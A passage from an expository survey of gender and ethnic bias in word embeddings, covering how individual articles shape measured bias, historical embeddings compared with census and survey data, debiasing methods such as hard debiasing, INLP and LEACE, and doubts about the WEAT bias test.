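where X_ij is the number of times words i and j occur near each other, u_j is the vector of j as a neighbour, b_i and c_j are the offsets, and f gives frequent pairs more weight. If u, b and c stay fixed, each vector w_i depends only on its own row of counts. The huge table then falls apart into one small table of 200 by 200 for each word. The estimate takes five steps:

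1. Train GloVe once on the whole corpus.
2. Subtract one article's counts from X to get a new table, X̃.
3. For each WEAT word in the article, calculate the slope of the error at the old vector, with the old and with the new counts: G_i(X) = sum over j of 2 f(X_ij) (w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j − log X_ij) u_j.
4. Use the curvature, H_i = sum over j of 2 f(X_ij) u_j u_jᵀ, to turn the change in slope into a change in the vector: w̃_i ≈ w_i − H_i⁻¹ [G_i(X̃) − G_i(X)].
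5. Calculate the effect size with the new vectors and subtract it from the old one.

The saving is large because WEAT uses so few words. The test of whether science words are associated with men and arts words with women uses 32, and an article can change only the vectors of the words it contains.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Brunet and colleagues could not check the estimated influence of single articles, because GloVe starts from random numbers and its results vary even on identical text. In ten runs on the *New York Times*, the effect size for science and arts averaged 1.14, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and this variation would hide the effect of any one article. They therefore deleted sets of 100 to 10,000 articles with the largest estimated influence in each direction, and retrained the vectors five times after each deletion.

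They did the same with about 29,000 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia, and with a second test, on whether musical instruments are closer to pleasant words than weapons are. In all four combinations of corpus and test, a straight line fitted to the estimated effect sizes accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the actual ones (r² ≥ 0.985). This comparison covers only sets from the two extremes, where differences are large, so it supports the ranking of the most influential articles better than the estimate for an ordinary one. When a deletion reversed the bias, the estimates were too small but still in the right order. Deleting random sets of articles changed the effect size significantly in only 2 of 36 cases, compared with 38 of 40 for the chosen sets.

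A simpler method is to recalculate the bias from the positive PMI table after each deletion, but it finds less influential documents. On Wikipedia, deleting the ten articles that this method ranked highest lowered the effect size by 4%, while deleting the ten selected using influence estimates lowered it by 40%.

The estimates were designed for GloVe but also worked for word2vec. Trained on the full *New York Times* corpus, word2vec had an effect size of 1.35 for science and arts. Brunet and colleagues then deleted the 10,000 articles estimated to contribute most to the bias in GloVe, under 1% of the corpus. The effect size in word2vec fell to 0.11, with no noticeable change in accuracy on analogy questions. Because the two programs learn in different ways, much of the measured bias must come from the articles rather than from how GloVe works.

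### Which articles mattered

Most of the 50 most influential articles had an understandable connection with the test. Those that raised the bias included obituaries of male astronomers, such as "Kaj Aage Strand, 93, Astronomer At the U.S. Naval Observatory", and "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences", a list of scientists, almost all men. Interviews with female doctors and scientists lowered it, as did "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", a report on unequal pay and recognition. Although that article describes discrimination, it lowered the bias because it puts words for women near "astronomy", and the training program uses only which words appear near each other.

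Deleting the obituaries is an odd remedy, because none of them has to contain a false or prejudiced sentence. The bias lies in whose deaths the newspaper reported and, before that, in who could become an astronomer. An editor checking each article for sexist remarks would probably leave most of them in.

Some of the influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only related words and some of the words for men or women. These articles affect the measured bias through indirect co-occurrence. If an obituary uses "he" near "telescope" and "observatory", training moves the vector for "he" towards their neighbour vectors. "Astronomy" occurs in similar contexts, so its vector points in much the same direction, and the cosine between "he" and "astronomy" rises even though the obituary never uses the word "astronomy". A search for sentences that contain both a gendered word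 and a test word would miss such articles.

A few cases made less sense. For example, an events guide for Long Island increased the bias even though it announced an astronomy evening held by a group called Woman in Science.

Many of the 50 articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. GloVe fits the logarithm of co-occurrence counts, so the same deletion has a larger effect on a rare word. Removing 10 of 1,000 co-occurrences lowers the logarithm by 0.01, while removing 10 of 20 lowers it by 0.69. Brunet and colleagues found that the logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 83% of the variation in how far the word moved relative to the other test words. WEAT does not adjust for this, because it gives "astronomy" the same weight as the more common "technology" when it averages over the list.

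A handful of articles about a rare word can therefore change the whole result, which helps explain why deleting 1,000 articles, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the effect in GloVe. Someone could exploit this to make a set of vectors pass the test. The fall from 1.35 to 0.11 also overstates how concentrated the bias is, because part of the fall reflects a few sensitive words rather than the general association of science with men. That association did weaken, though. When Brunet and colleagues placed the science and arts words on a line between male and female words, a measure closer to the gender direction, the deletions moved the words as expected.

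### A century of text and the census

Garg and colleagues asked what the articles and books themselves reflect, and they regarded the bias as evidence to keep. They told Stanford News (2018) that stereotypes in vectors can serve as a "historical lens" for studying society.

For the present, they used the Google News vectors. For the past, they used nine sets of word2vec vectors, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, which other researchers had trained on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English. They averaged the vectors of words for women, such as "she" and "female", into one vector and did the same for men. The bias of an occupation is then the difference between its distances from the two:

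bias(w) = |w − v_men| − |w − v_women|

A positive value means the occupation is closer to women. Lists of 20 common surnames represented the ethnic groups. This method could not cover Black Americans, because their most common surnames are largely the same as those of White Americans.

| Bias in the vectors compared with | r² |
|---|---|
| Women's share of each occupation, 2015 | 0.499 |
| Hispanic workers' share of each occupation, relative to White workers, 2010 | 0.279 |
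| Asian workers' share of each occupation, relative to White workers, 2010 | 0.065 |

The result for gender corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, which is lower than the 0.90 that Caliskan and colleagues found for 50 occupations but higher than the 0.57 that Sutton and colleagues found with British data. The result for Asian workers is barely significant (p = 0.041) and explains less than a tenth of the variation. So the claim that vectors reflect who does which job has good support for gender, some for Hispanic workers and very little for Asian workers.

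Surnames are also a noisy way to represent ethnic groups. "Smith" ranked first among the occupations closest to White surnames because it is itself a White surname, and Garg and colleagues left it out of the regressions. "Mason" was among the top ten for both White and Hispanic surnames. The top ten for Asian surnames included "professor", "physicist" and "scientist", which fits a familiar stereotype of Asian Americans better than the census data.

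The fitted line partly shows whether the vectors exaggerate, because an occupation with equal numbers of women and men should have a bias of zero. In the Google News vectors, such occupations were close to zero, with a slight bias towards men. In the historical vectors, they were biased towards men in every decade. The texts or the training therefore added a bias towards men that was not in the employment figures.

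The historical comparison was also weaker than the modern one. In some decades, women's share accounted for as little as 12% of the variation in bias between occupations. A single line fitted to all decades had an r² of 0.236, and allowing each decade its own level raised it only to 0.298. Garg and colleagues concluded that a given bias corresponds to about the same share of women in any decade. That holds for averages, but an estimate for one occupation in one decade would be very uncertain. The average bias across occupations moved steadily towards zero between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of the jobs grew.

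### Stereotypes beyond the employment figures

Some associations in the vectors cannot be checked against census data, so Garg and colleagues compared them with surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969, in which psychologists asked Princeton students which traits they thought typical of various peoples. For Chinese people, the students' answers accounted for 15% of the variation in how close each trait was to Chinese surnames in the vectors of the same decade. Changes in the answers between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47% of the variation in the changes in the vectors. These comparisons use very few words because the 1933 study listed only the 15 most frequent traits for each people.

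The adjectives associated with each group changed in ways that fit the history of the period. In the vectors for 1910, the adjectives closest to Asian surnames, compared with White ones, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". In those for 1990, they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive". The largest changes came in the 1960s, when a new law opened the United States to more Asian immigrants, and in the 1980s, when many of their children were growing up. For gender, the largest change from one decade to the next came between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for competence, such as "logical" and "thoughtful", slowly became more associated with women after 1960. At that rate, they would have been equally associated with both genders shortly after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change.

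The ranks of single words are less reliable. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives closest to women in 1920 and had left the top hundred by 1990, while "emotional" had risen. This shift may not reflect a cultural change, because in the Google News vectors "hysterical" is closer to women than "emotional" is. Garg and colleagues themselves warn against reading much into the rank of one word.

Garg and colleagues' most informative comparison used the crowd workers' ratings of occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected. On the occupations with both kinds of data, the ratings accounted for 65.5% of the variation in the vectors, and women's actual share accounted for 45.2%. Garg and colleagues then calculated how much more female each occupation was in the vectors, and in the raters' judgment, than the census would predict. The two differences had a correlation of 0.81, so where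 the vectors depart from the employment figures, they mostly do so in the same direction as people's stereotypes.

In a preprint with the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) also put the ratings and the employment figures into a single regression, which the published paper leaves out. The ratings remained a significant predictor of the bias, but the employment figures did not. This result doesn't prove that employment has no influence, because the ratings already reflect much of the information in the employment figures. People know, for example, that most nurses are women.

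### Women, men and age

Occupations are a difficult test case because the stereotype is partly true. If the vector for "nurse" is close to "she", it is hard to say how much of that closeness is accurate. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan chose the association between gender and age, for which the accurate value is roughly known. According to the US census, women and men at work do not differ systematically in age.

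The team measured how strongly the vectors in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, associate 3,495 social categories, including occupations and other social roles, with men rather than women and with old rather than young people. Categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old people, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed the same pattern. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, "secretary" and "intern" were among the categories at the young and female end, and "chairman of the board" and "director of research" were among those at the old and male end.

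The team found the same association in a collection of almost 1.4 million images and videos. More than 6,000 people judged the ages of faces in images from sources such as Google and Wikipedia, and rated the women as younger than the men. The difference was largest for prestigious occupations.

An experiment with more than 450 people tested whether such pictures affect beliefs. One group searched Google Images for pictures of people in various occupations, uploaded them and estimated the average age in each occupation. A control group uploaded unrelated pictures and made the same estimates. Compared with the control group, people who uploaded a picture of a woman guessed about two years lower, and those who uploaded a picture of a man guessed more than half a year higher. People were assigned to the groups at random, but those searching for occupations chose their own pictures. Someone who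 already imagined art teachers as young women may have been more likely to pick a picture of one, so part of the difference could have existed before the search.

In the last experiment, the team had ChatGPT write résumés for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names, nearly 17,300 for each gender. The women it invented were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had less experience. ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Science News reports that it gave the women's résumés lower scores than the men's, although among young applicants it scored the men lower.

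When ChatGPT wrote the résumés in the first stage of this experiment, the name was its only reason to make "Allison Baker" younger than "Matthew Owens", so the age difference is direct evidence of a stereotype. The scores from the second stage are harder to interpret because ChatGPT was scoring résumés it had written. A résumé with less experience might deserve a lower score, in which case the unfairness would be in the writing. To isolate bias in the scoring, an audit has to keep the résumé the same and change only the name, as later audits of embedding models in hiring do.

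### Could the two scales overlap?

A correlation of 0.87 is very high for two traits that are unrelated among real workers. Part of it could come from the method. Suppose the score for gender is a word's position along a line g from female to male, and the score for age its position along a line a from young to old. The correlation between the two scores is then

r = gᵀΣa / √(gᵀΣg · aᵀΣa)

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the category vectors. If the vectors varied equally in every direction, r would simply be the cosine of the angle between the two lines. It would depend entirely on the words that define the lines and not at all on the categories, and testing 3,495 of them would give no more evidence than testing 50.

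The words used to define one demographic attribute may well also reflect another. For example, "girl" and "boy" are one of the ten pairs from which Bolukbasi and colleagues computed their gender direction. Writers call grown women "girls" more often than they call grown men "boys", so subtracting one word's vector from the other can leave some age in the difference. Similarly, "senior" can mean an old person or a high rank, and high ranks have mostly gone to men.

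Real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so scores along two lines can be strongly correlated even when the cosine between the lines is small. Suppose the categories' coordinates in an invented three-dimensional space vary independently, with a variance of 16 along the first dimension and 1 along each of the others. Let the two lines have directions g = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The cosine between them is only 0.36. The covariance of the scores is 0.36 × 16 = 5.76, and each score has a variance of 5.76 + 0.64 = 6.4, so their correlation is 5.76 / 6.4 = 0.90.

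The correlation can remain high even when the lines are perpendicular. With a = (0.6, −0.45, 0.66), the cosine is zero but the correlation is still about 0.84, because both lines run partly along the dimension in which the categories differ most. That dimension could be social status, since "intern" and "chairman of the board" differ in status at least as much as in age or gender.

*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study in which Kurdi and colleagues used word vectors trained on 600 billion words of online text to score 20 social groups from unfriendly to friendly and from dumb to smart. A well-known theory of stereotypes predicts that the two scores should be unrelated or negatively correlated, but they were positively correlated. A general tendency to speak well or badly of a group could produce this result, since "friendly" and "smart" are both words of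 praise. But Kurdi and colleagues found the same correlation in people's responses on implicit tests, so it was not merely a product of the geometry of the vectors.

The association between "male" and "old" can be real even if the lines overlap. If words for old age are closer to men because writers use them that way, the overlap is part of the bias. But a correlation of 0.87 may reflect a few broad features of the vector space, so it should not be read as thousands of separate observations that agree. Agreement among nine models makes a quirk of one model unlikely, but if every model gets the same defining words, those words could still affect the result. Better checks would be to report the angle between the lines, to repeat the analysis with age words that don't imply rank, and to see how much correlation remains among categories of similar status. The direction of the bias is less in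 doubt than its size, because it also appears in the pictures, where it can be seen without any lines in a vector space.

### Record or distortion?

Garg and colleagues present vectors as a record of society. Delecourt, in an article by Dylan Walsh for the University of California, calls the association between women and youth a "statistical distortion of reality". The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they are based on comparing the vectors with different things.

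The vectors reflect the text fairly faithfully. Brunet and colleagues calculated the WEAT effect size for 2,000 random sets of words from the *New York Times*, using both GloVe vectors and the positive PMI table. The r² between the two was 0.725, so most of what the test finds in the vectors is already in the co-occurrence counts, although training clearly has some influence too. The r² between GloVe and word2vec was 0.803.

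The vectors' gender associations match people's beliefs well. They fit crowd ratings more closely than they fit employment figures, and the residuals are consistent with this. There is less evidence on ethnic stereotypes, and historical text represents people who got into print better than everyone else.

The view that vectors record the facts is the weakest of the three. It works for women's share of occupations, where beliefs largely match the facts, and the high correlations there made the vectors look more factual than they are. It fails for age, because the census shows almost no age difference between working women and men, while the vectors contain a large one. A historian can use vectors to study what writers associated with women in 1950, but should not use them to estimate how old working women were.

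The match with society may also differ between countries. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* applied WEAT to Wikipedia in 82 languages and to web text in 75. The result in its title would be surprising if rich countries treat women and men more equally. It does not settle whether the match differs, because women and men in rich countries may still choose, or end up in, very different occupations, and the vectors would then reflect a real difference. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Online images and texts portray women as less experienced than men* (2025) notes that the comparison of age used only American census data and participants, and that nobody has yet identified how the bias gets from industries and their images into AI systems.

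Accurate records may also become harder to distinguish from distortions over time. If pictures of young women lead people to expect young women in a job, as the search experiment suggests, employers may hire accordingly, and a later census would show an age difference that today's census does not. Guilbeault told Science News that organisations trying to be diverse hire young women and then fail to promote them. Text written about such workplaces would be accurate, and vectors trained on it would reflect a real age difference that earlier distortions had helped to create.

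<!-- Note to the editor: I did not use the ora.ox.ac.uk copy of Guilbeault et al. (S4). The researcher reports that the tool marked the article "not to be used" and said not to look for it elsewhere, and the question to you about this copy is still open. The census result, r = 0.87, the 3,495 categories and the eight further models come from your brief; the experiments come from the news coverage. The discussion of overlapping axes is therefore general and does not describe the paper's Methods, as you had asked. If you clear the copy, that part and the fuller experimental numbers can be added. -->

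## Attempts to remove the bias from word vectors, 2016–2023

A company that uses word vectors to rank CVs does not want them to contain stereotypes, though a historian may. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a method for removing stereotypes from the vectors, and researchers have since proposed many others. Most of these methods do what they were designed to do, but gender can remain in the vectors in forms that the designers did not consider.

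### Hard debiasing

Hard debiasing starts from the gender direction g, the line along which ten pairs such as "she" and "he" differ most. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "queen", keep their gender. From every other word, the program subtracts the component along g, and then rescales the result to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

In an invented three-dimensional example, g = (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "nurse" is (0.48, 0.60, 0.64). Its component along g is 0.48. Subtracting that component leaves (0, 0.60, 0.64), which has length 0.877. Dividing by this length gives the new unit vector, (0, 0.684, 0.730).

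Subtraction alone does not make "nurse" neutral, because "she" and "he" also differ in ways unrelated to gender. Suppose "she" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "he" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0). After the subtraction, "nurse" is closer to "he". To fix this, the program equalises each defined pair. It replaces the part of each word's vector outside g with the pair's average, here (0, 0.7, 0), then places the two words at equal distances on either side of that average along g, at (0.714, 0.7, 0) and (−0.714, 0.7, 0).

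| Cosine of "nurse" with | "she" | "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.744 | 0.192 |
| After subtracting the component of "nurse" along g | 0.410 | 0.547 |
| After also equalising "she" and "he" | 0.479 | 0.479 |

Equalising removes some useful distinctions between words, such as the fact that one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also described a softer version, in which the user chooses how much of the original similarities to keep.

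The method also changed some comparisons between neutral words. On the line from "football" to "softball", the five occupations at the softball end had been pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. After debiasing they were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator.

Dev and Phillips proposed subtracting the component along g from every word's vector, which avoids deciding which words are gendered by definition. They also tried changing the text instead of the vectors. Their program went through Wikipedia and swapped each word from a list of 75 gendered pairs for its partner with a probability of one half, so "he was a doctor" might become "she was a doctor". GloVe vectors trained on the new text still had a gender direction, though a less dominant one. The swap leaves in place the many other ways that texts indicate gender.

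### Confining gender to one coordinate

Hard debiasing discards information that some users need. In medicine, for example, a patient's gender can matter. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, instead trained GloVe to collect gender in one place, where users can keep it or delete it. Their method, GN-GloVe, splits each vector into a single gender coordinate, w_g, and a remainder, w_a, that should be neutral. Training minimises

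J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is GloVe's usual error. J_D falls as the gender coordinates of words such as "waiter" and "waitress" move apart. J_E penalises neutral words for any component along v, the average difference between the remainders of male and female words. It is the sum of (v · w_a)² over the neutral words. The program recalculates v at the start of each pass through the data.

Zhao and colleagues measured the average size of occupation words' components along the line between "he" and "she". It was 0.080 in GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 in GloVe after hard debiasing. GN-GloVe was better than hard-debiased GloVe at distinguishing definitions from stereotypes. Each test question had four word pairs, including a definitional pair such as "waiter" and "waitress" and a stereotypical pair such as "doctor" and "nurse". The definitional pair was the most similar to "he" and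 "she" in 97.7% of questions with GN-GloVe and 84.1% with hard-debiased GloVe. On 40 questions whose correct pairs had not been used in training, the figures were 75% and 25%.

They also ran an extrinsic test, using a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The CEO raised the salary of the receptionist because he is generous", "he" refers to the CEO, which fits the stereotype. Replacing "he" with "she" makes the sentence go against the stereotype. The F1 scores below combine the share of the program's links that are correct with the share of correct links that it finds.

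| Vectors | Sentences that fit the stereotype | Sentences against it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| GloVe after hard debiasing | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

Debiasing the word vectors roughly halved the difference in the pronoun program's output, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary text. The remaining difference may come partly from the program's own training texts, but the vectors also still contained information about gender.

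### What was left in the debiased vectors

To test both methods, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, used the gender direction on the original vectors to find the most male-biased and female-biased words. They then checked, without using that direction again, whether the debiased vectors still separated the two groups.

The clustering test divided the vectors of the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups by similarity alone. The classification test trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words, then used it to predict the gender of the other 4,000. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in either test. Another test counted how many of each occupation's 100 nearest neighbours had leaned male before debiasing, and correlated that count with the occupation's original bias.

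| Test | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering, accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classification, accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Occupations and their neighbours, correlation | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Much of the bias survives the subtraction because the gender direction g contributes little to the similarity between words. If two occupations have a cosine of 0.50 and each has a component of 0.2 along g, that direction contributes only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to their similarity. After subtraction and rescaling, the cosine is (0.50 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04) = 0.48. "Nurse" and "receptionist" are neighbours because they occur in similar texts, and their similarity is spread over hundreds of dimensions. Removing the gender direction makes "nurse" equally close to "he" and "she" but leaves it among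 "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

These accuracies overstate how much stereotype is left. The most biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding" on the female side and "training camp" on the male side, and such words would cluster by topic even in a society without prejudice. This objection applies less to the results for occupations, where the correlation fell only moderately. These remaining associations are also the most likely to matter in practice. A program trained on past hiring decisions can learn to score applicants higher for words typical of men's CVs without ever using "he" or "she".

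### Removing every linear trace

If one direction is not enough, one can keep removing directions until a classifier fails. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, called this iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each round trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, takes the classifier's weight vector u, and subtracts every vector's component along it:

x′ = x − ((u · x) / |u|²) u

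This is the same subtraction that hard debiasing uses, with a learned direction u in place of g. Afterward, u · x′ is zero for every vector, so the classifier gives every vector the same output. The next round trains a new classifier on the resulting vectors. The goal is "linear guarding", meaning that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than by always guessing the most common group.

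On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on words that had been male- or female-biased from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds of removing learned directions reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions defined by pairs such as "she" and "he" reduced it only to 80.7%. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared. However, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, and the correlation between occupations' original bias and that of their neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

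Later work showed that INLP uses more projections than necessary. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, achieved comparable linear guarding with a single projection, along the difference between the groups' mean vectors, and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why the means matter by proving that no linear classifier can predict a word's group better than a constant guess if, and only if, all groups have the same mean vector.

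One half of the proof uses the fact that, for the usual convex training losses, a group's average loss is never lower than the loss at its average score. If the groups have the same mean vector, every linear classifier gives them the same average score. Assigning that score to everybody therefore gives a loss no higher than the classifier's.

Many transformations equalise the means. LEACE is the linear one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the mean squared distance. It rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction in which the means differ, and reverses the rescaling:

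r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − mean)

W rescales the vectors, W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and P picks out the direction to remove. Suppose each vector has two numbers with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the groups' means differ only in the first number. Setting the first number to zero would equalise the means, with a mean squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces the first number with its best linear prediction from the second, which is 0.8 times the second number, and the mean squared change is only 0.36.

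The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose the vectors for women are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and those for men are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both means are (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, and logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, would give everyone a probability of one half. But the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a neural network can learn to compute it. Even a straight line separating (1, 1) from the other three points would classify three of the four correctly. The theorem allows this because it concerns the loss, not the number of correct answers.

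Both teams also tested their methods on about 400,000 online biographies from 28 professions, using BERT vectors. For each profession, they calculated the equal opportunity gap, which here is the difference between women and men in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession. They then took the root mean square over all professions. INLP lowered the gap from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. LEACE lowered the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Belrose and colleagues then refitted the profession classifier to the erased vectors, as anyone training a new system on them would do. The gap rose to 0.158, which undid most of the improvement, although the vectors were still linearly guarded.

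### Training against an adversary

The methods above edit finished vectors. Adversarial removal instead trains the network that produces them, the encoder h, to hide the attribute. One classifier, c, learns the actual task y from the vector h(x). A second one, the adversary, tries to predict the sensitive attribute z from the same vector. With L for the loss, the two sides pursue opposite goals:

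the adversary minimises L(adv(h(x)), z)

h and c minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(adv(h(x)), z)

The encoder therefore does best when its vectors serve the task without helping the adversary, and λ sets the balance between these goals. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, a simple way to train the encoder and adversary at once. The layer sits between them and passes vectors through unchanged. It multiplies the training corrections that flow back to the encoder by −λ, so a correction that would have made gender easier to predict from the vectors makes it harder.

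Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an attribute is gone from an encoder's vectors once an adversary can no longer predict it. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's vectors. Race in these data is estimated from dialect and location, and guessing would be 50% accurate in every test.

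| Encoder's task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

In the first case, the adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, no better than chance. The attacker, with the same architecture and data, still reached 56.0%, or 59.7% on new tweets. One likely reason is that the encoder is trained only against the current adversary, which has to keep adjusting as the vectors change, while the attacker trains on fixed vectors. Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the demographic information. Elazar and Goldberg advised against relying on adversarial training for fairness.

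Gradient reversal can still be useful when a text states gender openly. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested it with nine text representation models, including two from OpenAI, on synthetic CVs with deliberately biased suitability scores. They counted how many of the 100 truly best candidates each system placed in its own top 100. Gradient reversal narrowed the difference between men and women for all nine models. After they deleted names, pronouns and titles, a classifier could still predict gender with 74.5% to 80.2% accuracy, but gradient reversal narrowed the difference for only five models and widened it for the other four. The top 100 contains only about fifty people of each gender, so some of these changes amount to one or two candidates. Deleting the words improved fairness more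 than gradient reversal did on the original texts.

### What removal can promise

Recent methods try to remove the group information that linear erasure leaves behind. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not only their means. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder together with a decoder that has to rebuild the original vector from the erased one and the person's gender. Since the decoder receives the gender separately, the erased vector does not need to contain it, and a penalty discourages any statistical dependence between the erased vector and gender.

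On BERT vectors of the biographies, this reduced the accuracy of gender prediction to about 56%, roughly chance in these data, while profession prediction stayed at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, the best earlier method kept profession prediction at 61%. With vectors from the newer LLaMA-3.2-1B, accuracy was about 63% for gender and 81% for profession. Simai and colleagues prove that erasure is complete if the decoder rebuilds every vector perfectly and the erased vector is fully independent of gender, but training may not meet either condition. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping, which isn't true of biographies because women and men are unevenly distributed across professions.

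That uneven distribution limits even linear erasure, as He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved. Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the women but 30% of the men are nurses. A linear score for nursing averages 1 among nurses and 0 among surgeons, regardless of gender. Its average is then 0.8 for women and 0.3 for men, so the score reveals something about gender over the whole dataset even though it reveals nothing within either profession. In general,

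difference between the groups' averages = (0.8 − 0.3) × (average for nurses − average for surgeons)

LEACE has to make women's and men's average scores equal. It can do this by giving nurses and surgeons the same score, which destroys the information about professions. Otherwise, it must give women and men in the same profession different scores. For example, lowering every woman's score by 0.5 would equalise the averages at 0.3, but female nurses would then score 0.5 while male nurses still scored 1. A program could infer a nurse's gender from the score, and it would recognise fewer of the women as nurses.

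He and colleagues found such leakage within task groups after LEACE in all four image models they tested on photographs of faces. A check on the whole dataset can miss it entirely. A new linear classifier trained on the data used to fit LEACE will perform at chance by construction, so its failure doesn't show that the leakage is gone. They instead equalise the means within each task group, accepting that a person's profession will still hint at their gender. This requires knowing in advance what the vectors will be used for, which the publisher of a general-purpose embedding does not know.

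Removal can therefore prevent a given kind of classifier from finding a given attribute in data like those used to fit the eraser. This has been proved for linear classifiers, but for other kinds it has only been shown in experiments, and a better attacker could still recover the attribute. Removal does not guarantee fair decisions, as Simai and colleagues say of their own method. They also warn that incomplete erasure can create a false sense of protection. A system that uses the vectors has to be tested after its final training to find out whether it treats women and men with the same qualifications alike.

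## Doubts about the tests for bias, 2019–2025

A claim that vectors are biased, or that debiasing has worked, is only as reliable as the test behind it. The most common test, WEAT, compares how close two sets of target words are to two sets of attribute words. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues counted 34 papers since January 2020 that had used WEAT or its version for sentences. Other researchers had already shown that WEAT results can depend on factors unrelated to prejudice.

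### How the choice of words can decide the result

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that WEAT can show a gender bias in a word that is equally associated with women and men in the corpus. This happens because WEAT uses cosine similarity, which divides by the lengths of the vectors, and frequent words tend to have longer vectors.

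In the invented corpus of occupations and pronouns, "teacher" had a PMI of zero with both "she" and "he". Training word2vec with k = 5 false neighbours would push the dot product with each pronoun towards 0 − log 5 = −1.61. Suppose the vectors for "teacher" and "she" have length 2, and the vector for "he", the more frequent pronoun, has length 2.5. The cosine of "teacher" is then −1.61 / (2 × 2) = −0.40 with "she" and −1.61 / (2 × 2.5) = −0.32 with "he", so "teacher" looks slightly male. The error disappears if the attribute words are equally frequent. "Man" and "woman" roughly are in most corpora, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

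Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that with one target word on each side, the effect size d is always 2 or −2, its largest possible values. If the two words score s₁ and s₂, d is s₁ − s₂ divided by the standard deviation of the two scores, which is |s₁ − s₂| / 2. The size of the difference cancels out. By choosing the attribute words, they could make the same object look male or female:

| Target words | Attribute words | Difference in scores | d | Conclusion from WEAT |
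|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | "door" is more male |
| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | "door" is more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2.0 | "dog" is more male |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | "dog" is more female |

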